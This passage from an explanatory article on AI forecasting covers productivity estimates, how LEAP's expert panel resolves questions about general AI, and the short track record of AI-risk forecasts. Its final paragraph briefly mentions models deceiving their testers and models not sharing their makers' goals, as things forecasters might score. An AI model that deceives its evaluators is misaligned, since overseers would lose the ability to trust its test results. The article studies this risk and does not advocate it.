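| 1.04 | Lower end of a METR study | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |

A forecaster can predict every benchmark score correctly and still be unsure which of these rows to use. An earlier METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer with AI tools, at a time when scores on programming benchmarks were rising.

Forecasts of general AI also need someone to decide when it has arrived. LEAP asks for the probability that more than half of its panel will agree, before 2100, that it exists. The median expert gave 80% and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. This makes the question resolvable, but it tests forecasts of the panel's opinion as well as forecasts of AI. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) noticed a similar issue in a question about which of several scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. The institute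 had reported a 23% probability of rapid progress, but the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario. An expert who was sure of that exact share would see no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute corrected its wording.

Forecasts of AI risk have the shortest record. In the 2025 survey, the closest thing to a risk forecast concerned OpenAI's danger ratings, which cover what a model could help someone do rather than how likely a disaster is. Another LessWrong reader objected that the graders of *AI 2027* could measure revenue and test scores but could not tell whether a model shared its makers' goals until something went wrong. An evaluator could still score forecasts of specific failures, such as whether a model will deceive its testers in a defined experiment by a given date. A good record on those questions would show that forecasters understand how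 models misbehave, but not that they can predict how people would respond.
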